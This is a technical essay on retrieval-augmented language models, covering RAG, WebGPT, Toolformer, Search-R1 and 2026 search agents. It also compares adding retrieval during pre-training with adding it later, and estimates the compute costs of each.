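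Splitting documents into chunks can separate a statement from the context needed to understand it. A chunk about 3% revenue growth is of little use if the company's name is in the previous chunk. To address this, Anthropic has a model write a short summary to put in front of each chunk before indexing. According to Rijo, this cut failed retrievals by 49% in Anthropic's own tests. With a second model re-ranking the results, the failure rate for the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 1.9%. Collections of under 200,000 tokens, or roughly 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole, without search.

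### Fine-tuning the reader and half of the retriever

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from a Facebook AI Research system that did involve training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez et al., 2020) combined two already-trained models. The generator was BART, a 400-million-parameter model that reads an input and writes an output. The retriever was DPR, which had learned from examples to match questions with passages, and it searched 21 million passages of Wikipedia.

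Like REALM, the system averages over the passages it retrieves, but there are two versions of the average. For a question x, an answer y made up of tokens yᵢ, and the best few passages z, they are

RAG-Sequence: p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × Πᵢ p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token: p(y | x) ≈ Πᵢ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(yᵢ | x, z, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Sequence scores the whole answer against one passage at a time, then averages the scores across passages. RAG-Token averages across passages at every token, so it can take different parts of an answer from different passages. In one test, the model had to write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One passage mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*. Suppose the retriever gives each passage a weight of 0.5, and each passage makes its own title 90% likely and the other 10% likely. If each title counts as one token, RAG-Sequence gives a clue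 with both titles a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Training updates the generator and the question encoder, while the document encoder and the index stay fixed, as when Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM. RAG-Sequence, which had no pre-training with retrieval, answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 40.4% for REALM. On development questions, it scored 44.0% when the question encoder was trained, 41.2% when the whole retriever was frozen, and 31.8% with BM25. However, DPR had already been trained on labelled passages for these questions, which gave the system a strong start.

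The generator could also answer from knowledge stored in its weights. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time, whereas a system that can only copy answers from passages would always be wrong.

Lewis and colleagues then tested whether replacing the database would update the model's answers without any change to its weights. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the model who held each one. With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with a 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other.

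### Learning to browse from human examples

RAG searches once, using the question itself as the query. WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI model that could keep searching, learned from people. It is a version of GPT-3 that uses a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page, and replies with a command to search Bing, follow a link, find text on the page, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. It keeps no other memory between steps. When it stops browsing, it writes an answer from the question and the passages it quoted.

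Training on ordinary text doesn't teach a model to use these commands, so the team collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which people chose the better of two answers, and trained a reward model to predict these choices. The best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted reward. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

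Choosing the best of 64 answers improved results more than reinforcement learning did. People preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time. When that model was further trained with reinforcement learning instead, people preferred its new answers 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts help because the web is unpredictable, and a system that has tried many sites can judge them with hindsight.

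### Toolformer's filter

Demonstrations are expensive. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, instead had a model produce its own examples of when a tool helps. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a few written examples and had it insert candidate calls into ordinary web text. The tools included a Wikipedia search engine, a calculator and a question-answering system. A program ran every call, and a filter then decided which ones to keep, based on how well the model predicted the text that followed:

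Lᵢ(z) = −Σⱼ wⱼ₋ᵢ × log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

Here i is the position of the call, xⱼ is the token at position j, counting from i onwards, and z is whatever the program puts in front of the text. The weights w are largest just after the call and reach zero after five tokens. The filter compares two cases. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The call survives if

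L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. Including the call without its result matters, because a query such as "When was Dante born?" already hints that a date comes next. Only the result's own contribution counts.

The first token after the call has a weight of one third in the loss. If a search lowers the loss on "1265" from 6.9 nats to 0.1 and changes nothing else, the weighted loss falls by about 2.3. In the web text, a question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the figure, lowered the loss by 2.08. About 61,000 examples with a Wikipedia search remained with the filtering threshold τ at 1, and about 14,000 with τ at 2.

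Toolformer's loss-based filter keeps some irrelevant search results. For an advertisement promising a "fast train to success", a search for those words returned a page about a song called "Fast Train". The result lowered the loss by 0.92, so the filter kept it. Schick and colleagues argue that a few such examples are useful because they teach the model not to follow every result. QueryLM's word-overlap filter leaves less of this noise in its training data.

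After fine-tuning on the text with the surviving calls, the model answered 17.7% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 12.2% for a copy fine-tuned on the same text without calls. GPT-3, with no tools and about 25 times as many parameters, scored 22.6%. On TriviaQA, the gain was smaller, from 45.6% to 48.8%. The gains were limited partly because the search engine was simple and the model could make only one call per input, so it could not rephrase a query that failed. The model had also never seen one call build on another, because the program had generated each call independently.

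### Search-R1 and learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make a series of searches without example searches to imitate. Search-R1 (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), now a standard method for this, starts with a pre-trained Qwen2.5 model and a prompt that explains how to reason, search and answer. The model may take up to four actions per question, and each search returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

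One of the test questions was "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The trained model first reasoned that it had to identify the singer and searched for "Curious fragrance information". The top passage described a perfume by Britney Spears. The model then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and found a passage saying she was born in McComb, Mississippi. A third search, for the location of McComb, confirmed this. The model answered "McComb, Mississippi", which matches the reference answer and would have earned a reward of 1 in training. A copy trained by reinforcement learning without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

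During training, the reward has to be turned into changes to the weights. The algorithm, PPO, compares each result with what it expected and makes the tokens that led to better results more likely. In simplified form, it maximises

J(θ) = (1 / Σₜ Iₜ) × Σₜ Iₜ × Aₜ × π(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

The sums run over all the tokens in an attempt, including the retrieved ones. π(yₜ) is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns to token yₜ given its context, and π_old is that probability before the update. Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better the attempt went than expected. The mask Iₜ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens that came from the search engine. The full objective also limits how far one update can move each probability.

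Without the mask, training on the successful attempt above would have raised the probability of everything in it, including Wikipedia's list of the perfume's notes of magnolia and pear. The model didn't choose those words, so making them more likely teaches it nothing about searching, and after a failed attempt the same update would make good text less likely. Each search can add up to 500 retrieved tokens, while a query may have only four or five, so the retrieved text could easily have more influence on the update than the query. The mask here is meant to keep training stable, whereas LMLM and QueryLM mask results in pre-training mainly to keep facts out of the weights. Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 34.3% to 43.1%.

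Jin and colleagues tested the models on seven question sets, four of which are multi-hop. Training used questions from only two of the seven. These are the average percentages of exact matches, using the better-scoring version of each trained model:

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no training | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| One search, passages in the prompt | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
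| Reinforcement learning without search | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 32.5 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

Ordinary RAG barely improved with model size, while Search-R1 improved a lot. On Musique, the hardest of the multi-hop sets, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.8% with one search and 19.6% with Search-R1. Larger models may be better at planning a chain of searches, which they can't do when limited to a single fixed search.

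The comparison with RAG probably overstates how much the model learned about searching. The RAG models were not trained on the questions, so they had not learned to give the short answers that score well under exact matching. No baseline was trained by reinforcement learning to read one fixed set of passages, so the experiment also does not separate better searching from better reading.

Retrieving five passages per search instead of three lowered the average from 43.1% to 40.0%. Jin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant passages train the model to rely less on what it retrieves.

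Researchers were still using this recipe in late 2026. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) trains its agents with masked results, four search turns and a reward for exact matches, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The recipe's main weakness is that a single reward at the end does not show which search helped. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) credits individual searches based on the evidence they return, and gives no positive credit to a search that returns nothing new. Its 3-billion-parameter agents still repeated queries at a rate of 25% to 30%. At 7 billion parameters, the rate was below 8.5% for every method tested.

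The same paper found that instruction-tuned models could already use a search tool before reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.28 searches per question, although it made formatting mistakes in 10.6% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on abilities the model already has from pre-training and instruction tuning.

### Search agents in late 2026

A modern search agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's tools and manages its input. The harness in *CocoonBench* (2026) is typical. One tool returns ten Google results for a query. Another downloads a page of up to 200,000 characters and passes it to a second model, which summarises it. Two more tools run commands and Python code. When the input reaches 65,536 tokens, the harness compresses the earlier results. The harness in *Jais 3* (2026) instead deletes all earlier searches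 and results at 95,000 tokens.

Developers can use one harness with many models. *CORE* (2026) tests its search method with GPT-5.4, which is available only through OpenAI's interface, and with two models whose weights anyone can download. One of these, Tongyi-DeepResearch, was trained on synthetic data to seek information, both in post-training and in "mid-training", a stage between general pre-training and the usual fine-tuning. Search training is therefore moving earlier in some systems, though not as early as in RETRO or QueryLM.

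The most widely used test is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are difficult to find on the web. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 91.2%, the highest result in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, an August 2026 survey. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% in agentic search, ahead of Claude Fable 5. In its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI described the model as state of the art on browsing.

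Smaller models can score far lower. In the August survey, the Indian models Sarvam-105B and Sarvam-30B scored 49.5% and 35.5% on BrowseComp. *CAFE* (2026) trained an older 7-billion-parameter model, from the same family as Search-R1's, and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. The model scored 4.4% before training, 6.8% after fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning, and 7.7% with the paper's method.

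Scores from live web search are hard to compare because they depend on the harness as well as the model. *Jais 3* states that its BrowseComp scores are not strictly comparable for this reason. BrowseComp-Plus avoids part of the problem by taking 830 of the BrowseComp questions and giving every model the same 100,195 documents to search.

These scores don't measure how much search contributes to a model's everyday accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* chart put the share of incorrect factual claims at 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.7% for the older o3. Both models had browsing on, so web access did not make them equally reliable. With browsing off, Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists gpt-5-thinking at 55% correct and 40% hallucinated on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA's questions are deliberately difficult, unlike ordinary ChatGPT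 questions, so its error rate can't be compared with the one in OpenAI's chart.

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) offers a fairer comparison because it asked models the same 250 questions about nuclear fusion with and without retrieval, and the same panel of judge models scored the answers. The average score of Gemma 4, an open Google model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 with one research tool and to 49.4 with another. GPT-5.4 improved little, probably because its weights already held most of what the questions required, so this result may not carry over to recent events or obscure facts.

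### Where added retrieval fails

Crespin and colleagues point out that models can ignore retrieved evidence or mix it with what they learned in training, so a reader can't tell which claims have a source. Rijo cites a 2023 study, "Lost in the Middle", in which models used information better when it was at the start or end of a prompt than when it was in the middle.

KARLA, Crespin and colleagues' own system, tries to fix this by fine-tuning. The model learns to write a lookup whenever it is about to state a fact, and the program marks the returned value as coming from the knowledge base. In 10% of the training lookups, the program returns a failure signal instead, so the model also learns to continue from memory. Averaged over four model sizes, KARLA's perplexity on general-knowledge text was 5.89, compared with 7.03 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same text. When every lookup failed, as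 it would if the database were unavailable, KARLA's perplexity was 7.40, worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The test passages were synthetic and came from the same knowledge base, which favours KARLA.

Passages can also be wrong or one-sided. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought", drawing on an unreliable source. Nakano and colleagues warn that training on human ratings encourages a model to pick references that look convincing, even if they don't fairly represent the evidence. Citations also make errors more persuasive by making answers appear more authoritative.

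Repeated search can make a model less likely to decline a question it can't answer. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about features of the game Minecraft. Some questions concerned features released after the cutoff date of the searchable documents, so the models should have declined to answer. A single round of retrieval made models decline more often in 38 of 40 configurations. When the models could judge the results themselves and search up to twice more, they declined less often than with a single round in 30 of the 40. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. The extra searches may have turned up related material that the models mistook for an answer.

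Better search engines cannot make up for a query that the model never writes, as in the example of the two medicines, or for one built on a wrong guess. If the model in the perfume example had relied on its guess, it would have searched for Beyoncé's birthplace and found an accurate page about the wrong singer. More broadly, Nakano and colleagues note that WebGPT inherits GPT-3's biases, which affect what it searches for and what it keeps. It also tends to accept assumptions built into a question, so a loaded question can lead it to search for evidence on only one side. Search training might help a model catch some of these mistakes, since the first search in the perfume example named the right singer.

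Retrieval added after pre-training also delays answers, lengthens the input and requires storage for large indexes (*Mixture-of-Memories*, 2026). *From Lookups to Lessons* (Han, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to avoid repeating the same lookup. A finished model first makes predictions using retrieved evidence. A small memory network attached to the model then learns to adjust the model's predictions without the evidence so that they match the earlier ones. The main model's weights stay fixed, and answering requires no search. But correcting a fact then means retraining the memory network instead of editing a document, so the method loses one of retrieval's main advantages.

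## Can retrieval taught late match retrieval taught early?

Systems that add search after pre-training can work very well, but their scores don't show what developers lose by waiting. Premise 5 of the argument for early retrieval is that later training cannot cheaply produce the same result. Testing this premise requires two models that differ only in when retrieval was added, and such pairs are rare.

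### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two models being compared should have the same architecture. RETRO++ could read extra passages through its encoder, which may explain part of its lead over an ordinary model. The models being compared should also use the same amount of computation, as QueryLM and its baselines did.

Both models also need the same database, because the choice of text can greatly affect accuracy. In one experiment with *Atlas*, a retrieval system from Meta, changing only the pre-training index from Wikipedia to general web text cut accuracy on Natural Questions from 42.7% to 32.9%, even though both versions searched Wikipedia to answer the questions.

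Researchers most often fail to control for the amount of search data. The largest QueryLM processed about 36 billion tokens of queries and search results in pre-training, while the fine-tuning meant to let the ordinary model catch up was about a thousand times smaller. If the early model does better, it could be because it started early or because it had far more practice. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the late model on the same searches in one block at the end.

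No retrieval experiment seems to have controlled all four conditions. The RETRO paper contains an imperfect comparison that can still be informative, because its flaw favours the side that does worse than expected.

### RETRO-fitting

Borgeaud and colleagues added retrieval to ordinary models that had already been trained, in four sizes, a method they called RETRO-fitting. They froze every existing weight, added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention layers with random starting weights, and trained only those new parts. In the largest model, the new parts held about 550 million of the 7.5 billion weights, or 7%. Training covered 6 million sequences (about 12 billion tokens), or 3% of the original pre-training run.

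The fitted models quickly overtook the ordinary ones at predicting text. They came close to the RETRO models trained with retrieval from the start, even though those had seen more than thirty times as many sequences with retrieved neighbours. On Wikitext103, adding retrieval later worked better. A RETRO model trained from scratch on the benchmark's small training set overfitted and did worse than a model with no retrieval, while the fitted model lowered validation perplexity from 21.53 to 18.46.

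This is good evidence against premise 5, at least for the skill that RETRO needs. A model can learn to read neighbours after it has learned everything else, with little extra training. The result also bears on premise 4. The fitted models could not free any capacity in their frozen weights, so if early retrieval had a large general benefit, the models trained from scratch should have had a clear lead.

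Text prediction scores could hide such a benefit, though. Most of RETRO's gain seems to come from tokens that also appear in the neighbours, so two models that copy equally well will have similar losses even if one of them reasons better. The paper gives no question-answering score for a fitted model. A fixed rule runs RETRO's searches, so the experiment doesn't test whether a finished model can learn when to search or what to search for.

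### Atlas and a second round of pre-training

Atlas starts from two already trained networks, Google's T5 language model and a retriever called Contriever, and continues pre-training them together. The language model fills in missing spans of text while reading 20 retrieved passages for each example. In the experiments on a 3-billion-parameter version, this joint pre-training lasted 10,000 steps of 64 examples each.

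To measure how much the stage matters, Gautier Izacard and his co-authors also built a version without it, which first used retrieval during fine-tuning. The table gives scores after fine-tuning on 64 or 1,024 examples, both on Natural Questions (NQ) alone and averaged over NQ, a fact-checking test and a dialogue test.

| Version | NQ, 64 examples | Average, 64 examples | NQ, 1,024 examples | Average, 1,024 examples |
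|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 6.5 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 34.2 |
| Retrieval only in fine-tuning | 9.0 | 30.0 | 9.9 | 34.9 |
| Joint stage, retriever frozen | 39.9 | 42.2 | 45.3 | 51.1 |
| Joint stage, retriever trained | 45.0 | 45.7 | 44.9 | 51.0 |

Without joint pre-training, the model learned almost nothing about using retrieved passages, even from a thousand questions. Izacard and his co-authors call joint pre-training crucial for learning from few examples, and these results support that. But this stage was short and came after ordinary pre-training. The experiment shows that a model needs training in reading passages, but that this training can come late.

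A large fine-tuning set can also provide much of the benefit of the joint stage. Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads passages the same way and also starts from T5, never had such a stage. Trained on the full set of Natural Questions, its two versions scored about 9 and 13 points below the largest Atlas, which scored 64.0%. The systems differ in other ways too, so the joint stage may account for only part of those gaps. With only 64 questions for fine-tuning, leaving out the joint stage lowered the score by 36 points.

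Most of the benefit came from training the language model. Also training the retriever raised the average by 3.5 points with 64 examples but did not raise it with 1,024. In REALM, most of the gain came from the improved retriever, perhaps because it had more room to improve than Contriever.

### InstructRetro and the backbone without its encoder

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023), the NVIDIA team that had reproduced RETRO, later tried late retrieval on a much larger model. In *InstructRetro*, they took a 43-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of plain text and continued its pre-training for 100 billion tokens with RETRO's retrieval. By their count, Atlas had trained with retrieval on at most 327 million tokens. They also continued a second copy of the model on the same 100 billion tokens without retrieval. The retrieval version needed 31% more GPU time for this stretch,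 or 2.58% more over the whole pre-training run.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA let all the weights train, which worked better than freezing the original ones in a test on a model with 823 million parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind had consistently found the opposite. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, may explain the disagreement. DeepMind's rate for its smaller models was ten times the one NVIDIA used in this test, and large steps are more likely to damage what a finished model has learned. NVIDIA also trained for about eight times as many tokens.

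The model that continued training with retrieval predicted text about as well as an ordinary model with four times the parameters, while the copy without retrieval improved only slightly. The team then tuned both models on 128,000 example conversations. Few of these had useful neighbours, so the team switched off the retrieval encoder during this tuning. For testing, the team put the relevant passages in both models' prompts and ran the retrieval-trained model both with its encoder on and with it off.

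| Test | Ordinary model | Retrieval-trained, encoder off | Retrieval-trained, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| Quoref | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are scored by exact match, and the other tests by word overlap with a reference answer. The tuned backbone did slightly better without RETRO's encoder than with it. With the encoder off, the two models have identical architectures, so the backbone's lead must come from how they were trained. The average relative lead was 7% over eight question sets and 10% over four sets with longer answers. The 16% average on three summarisation tests is less impressive because one set of government reports improved by 39% and the other two by only 4% to 5%.

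The gains were smallest on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where a search engine supplied the passages and the model may already have been able to answer many of the questions without them. They were larger on tests that came with a text to read closely. This pattern fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that training with retrieval made the model better at using information in its input. The improvement carried over to passages in the prompt, even though the neighbours had entered through the encoder during training. Every test in the table supplied a text, so the gains do not show whether retrieval had freed any capacity for reasoning.

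Nobody has pre-trained a model of this size with RETRO's retrieval from the start, so the early and late approaches can't be compared directly. The closest comparison is with the team's earlier work, where Wang and colleagues trained a 9.5-billion-parameter model with retrieval throughout. After instruction tuning, it beat its counterpart pre-trained without retrieval by 1.4 points on Natural Questions. The 43-billion-parameter model, which had retrieval only for the last 8% of its pre-training, beat its own counterpart by 1.9. The two experiments differ in model size, retriever and tuning data, but there is no sign that starting late hurt performance on this test.

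### Timing in other kinds of training

Research on other kinds of training data gives more support to premise 5. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Monti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of timing. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mixing in one of three specialised collections (symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs) of about 300 million tokens each. When the collection makes up 5% of the training data, the model sees 10 billion specialised tokens, which is about 33 passes through the collection. A control model trained on general text alone. The team then fine-tuned every model on the specialised collection until further passes stopped improving its predictions on held-out text, so the control model was not limited by too little fine-tuning.

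The early models still did better after fine-tuning. Their loss on held-out text was 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry. These differences are small, but a control model needed 1.75 times as much pre-training to match the early model on music. On proofs, an early model with 1 billion parameters beat a control with 3 billion.

Baek and colleagues attribute the advantage of early training to overfitting during fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned only on specialised text starts to memorise it after about five passes, whereas in pre-training the surrounding general text prevents this. Models that saw the specialised text early also had less left to learn, so fine-tuning changed them less and they forgot less of their general knowledge.

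This explanation only partly applies to search. Specialised data is scarce, but an annotator model can write billions of tokens of search examples, so a model that learns search late need not repeat the same few examples until it overfits. But early training helped most with data unlike web text, and ordinary web text contains nothing like a search call followed by its results. When the specialised collection was small, though, introducing it later in pre-training worked better than repeating it from the beginning.

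In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested when to teach models a skill, reasoning, which makes their experiment a closer parallel to search. They pre-trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens. For some models, worked answers to mathematics, code and science problems made up 20% of the text, while the baseline had none. They then fine-tuned all the models on reasoning data and put them through a round of reinforcement learning.

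The baseline did not catch up, even after intensive fine-tuning on high-quality data. The gap widened at each stage and reached 19% on the hardest benchmarks. Fine-tuning on more data did not close it. Scaling up with examples of mixed quality left the average score unchanged and lowered mathematics scores by about 5%.

The amount of training differed here too. The early models had trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning text before fine-tuning started. The fine-tuning set had 4.8 million samples, which would come to about 155 billion tokens if every one filled the model's 32,000-token limit, and the real total was probably far lower. Akter and colleagues therefore show that fine-tuning of this size does not make up for missing pre-training data, but not what would happen if the baseline trained on the same 200 billion tokens at the end.

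### Why QueryLM kept a lead and RETRO did not

After search-heavy fine-tuning, QueryLM still led the ordinary models by 2.5 to 3.8 points, whereas RETRO-fitting nearly closed the gap with models trained with retrieval from the start. Both results can be true because the models that learned retrieval late had to learn different things and received very different amounts of training.

A RETRO-fitted model only has to read what a fixed rule retrieves, while QueryLM also has to decide when to search and write the query. Those seem to be the skills that fine-tuning didn't fully teach. Ponkshe and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on multi-hop questions with a local search index. When each model could search only once, the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model scored 21.5% and QueryLM scored 20.2%. A second search raised QueryLM's score by 1.5 points and the ordinary model's by only 0.2,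 which brought them level. At this size, early training seems to have helped with following up on a search more than with reading its results.

RETRO-fitting also used about 350 times as many tokens as QueryLM's fine-tuning. More training on search seems to narrow the gap. Switching from the standard mixture of fine-tuning data to a search-heavy one cut QueryLM's lead by between a third and three-fifths.

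Practice cannot be the whole explanation, though. The same fine-tuning set equaled 0.3% of the smallest model's pre-training tokens and 0.04% of the largest's, yet the smallest ordinary model stayed furthest behind. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn to search. If that trend continued, premise 5 would be weakest for the very large models that developers deploy.

Borgeaud and colleagues also scored RETRO-fitting on text prediction, whereas QueryLM was scored on answering questions. If the tests were swapped, RETRO-fitting might look less successful and QueryLM's advantage might look smaller.

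### The missing comparison with reinforcement learning

Nobody seems to have tested premise 5 against large-scale reinforcement learning on search, which is the strongest form of late training. Ponkshe and colleagues' fine-tuning did not include the kind of training used for Search-R1, so their result doesn't show how much of QueryLM's lead would remain after such training.

The experiment would give QueryLM and its compute-matched baseline the same search engine and the same large number of practice questions, and track both scores during training. In Akter and colleagues' work, the early lead in reasoning survived reinforcement learning, but that stage made only one pass over its data. Unlike fine-tuning on a fixed set, reinforcement learning on search lets the model generate its own practice and continue until it stops improving. An ordinary model that begins with worse queries might only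 need more attempts to reach the same level. Early search training would then save some reinforcement learning, and its value would depend on which of the two takes less compute.

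## Cost and speed of iteration

If early search training mainly saves some reinforcement learning later, its value depends on how much computation and time each approach takes. The last premise of the argument for early retrieval is that the gain outweighs the computation and time needed to retrieve throughout pre-training. The computation is fairly easy to estimate and can be modest. The larger burden is probably the time it takes to change a design once a model has trained on it.

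### Looking up a trillion tokens

Suppose a developer uses RETRO's method to pre-train a model on one trillion tokens. RETRO looks up neighbours for every 64-token chunk, which comes to

10¹² / 64 ≈ 15.6 billion lookups

Borgeaud and colleagues reported that each lookup took 10 milliseconds. At that speed, the roughly 15.6 billion lookups needed for one trillion training tokens would take about five years if made one after another. For the 15 trillion training tokens in Morris and colleagues' example, the lookups would take about 74 years.

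The lookups don't depend on one another, so developers can run them in parallel beforehand. About 260 parallel searches would finish the trillion-token job in a week. At the 4 milliseconds that Wang and colleagues measured for large batches, about 100 would be enough. Recording the two nearest database entries for every chunk, at 8 bytes per entry, would take only 250 gigabytes.

The developer also has to embed the database before searching it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* gives two rules of thumb for the computation, counted in single arithmetic operations:

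training ≈ 6 × N × D

embedding ≈ 2 × Nₑ × R

N is the number of parameters in the language model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Nₑ is the number of parameters in the embedding network and R is the number of tokens in the database. Training takes three times as much computation per parameter and token because the model has to process the text and then work backwards to find how each weight should change. Dividing the second rule by the first gives

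embedding / training ≈ (Nₑ / N) × (R / D) / 3

A model with 7.5 billion parameters, the size of the largest RETRO, could use the same trillion tokens for training and for its database. Embedding those tokens with a 110-million-parameter network, the size of BERT-base, would add about 0.5% to the training computation. Embedding them with the 8-billion-parameter network used in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* would add 36%.

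Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, converts such counts into GPU time by assuming that pre-training runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed. At 25% of an NVIDIA H800's top speed, the training would take about 51,000 GPU-hours, the small embedding network about 250, and the large one about 18,000.

Using the neighbours can take more compute than preparing them. Pre-training with RETRO's retrieval took NVIDIA's team 31% more GPU time, which would add about 16,000 GPU-hours here. QueryLM has no neighbours to prepare, but its searches made its web corpus 57% longer.

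Gordon (2022), an engineer, benchmarked a RETRO-style database and found that building and querying it was orders of magnitude cheaper than training and running large networks. He could not see why anyone would model language without retrieval. But his comparison covers a database whose design is already settled, and a developer who is still experimenting may have to rebuild the database many times.

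### What a change of design costs

Saved neighbours depend on the embedder, the chunk length and the database. Vectors from two embedders are not comparable, so switching embedders means embedding the whole database again and repeating all 15.6 billion lookups. Halving the chunk length to 32 tokens also means embedding the database again, and it doubles the number of lookups.

Adding text is easier. When developers add training text, they need to look up neighbours only for the new chunks. When they add text to the database, the old neighbours remain usable, although closer ones may now exist. If they saved the distances to the old neighbours, they can search only the new text and keep whichever neighbours are closest.

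Then a model has to train on the new neighbours, because only training can show how they affect its weights. Doostmohammadi and colleagues improved RETRO's predictions by switching to BM25 at test time, so a finished model can benefit from a better retriever. But switching at test time can't show whether training with the new retriever would free capacity for reasoning, because the weights are already fixed.

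| Change | RETRO | QueryLM | Search added after pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or correct a document | Embed its chunks | Update the search index | Update the search index |
| Replace the search method | Embed the database again and repeat the lookups before any further training | Switch engines | Switch engines |
| Change the length of retrieved text | Repeat the lookups and retrain | Prepare the corpus again and retrain, or fine-tune | Change a setting, and perhaps fine-tune |
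| Change when the model searches | Change the fixed rule, and perhaps retrain | Annotate again and retrain, or fine-tune | Fine-tune or use reinforcement learning |

QueryLM is much less rigid than RETRO, but its pre-training text still determines how often it searches and how much retrieved text it is trained to handle. A developer could adjust both later, but large changes would remove part of the reason for setting them during pre-training.

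### Why experiments are quicker after pre-training

If pre-training takes three months and a round of search training takes two weeks, a team that builds retrieval into pre-training can try four full-sized designs in a year, one after another. A team that pre-trains once has nine months left for about 19 rounds of search training. A failed round leaves the base model intact, and with spare GPUs the team can run several rounds from the same base model at once.

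Teams narrow this gap by testing pre-training ideas on small models, as Borgeaud and colleagues did with their 247-million-parameter RETRO. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones. With equally good queries, QueryLM beat the ordinary model at 1.4 billion parameters but lost to it at 3.3 billion.

Published accounts suggest that experiments take up most of the computation in model development. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used a minority of the research and development compute at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending counts a final run separately from the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for it. If retrieval makes each pre-training experiment 31% more expensive, the developer pays that extra cost many times before the final run begins.

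These estimates are rough. Varying chip efficiency alone within its assumed range can change the estimated cost of a training run by a factor of more than two.

Time matters as well as compute. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, a larger effort would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably chose not to wait because of market pressure. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

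Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a three-way trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference (running the finished model for users). In 2025, companies lacked the computing power to scale up pre-training while also running inference and experiments. Adding retrieval would have made pre-training need even more computing power.

A base model can stay in use through several releases. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months the company's gains came from post-training alone. If GPT-4o had been a RETRO model, OpenAI would have chosen its chunk length and encoder before all of those releases, and could have replaced them only by adding new parts to the finished model, as RETRO-fitting does.

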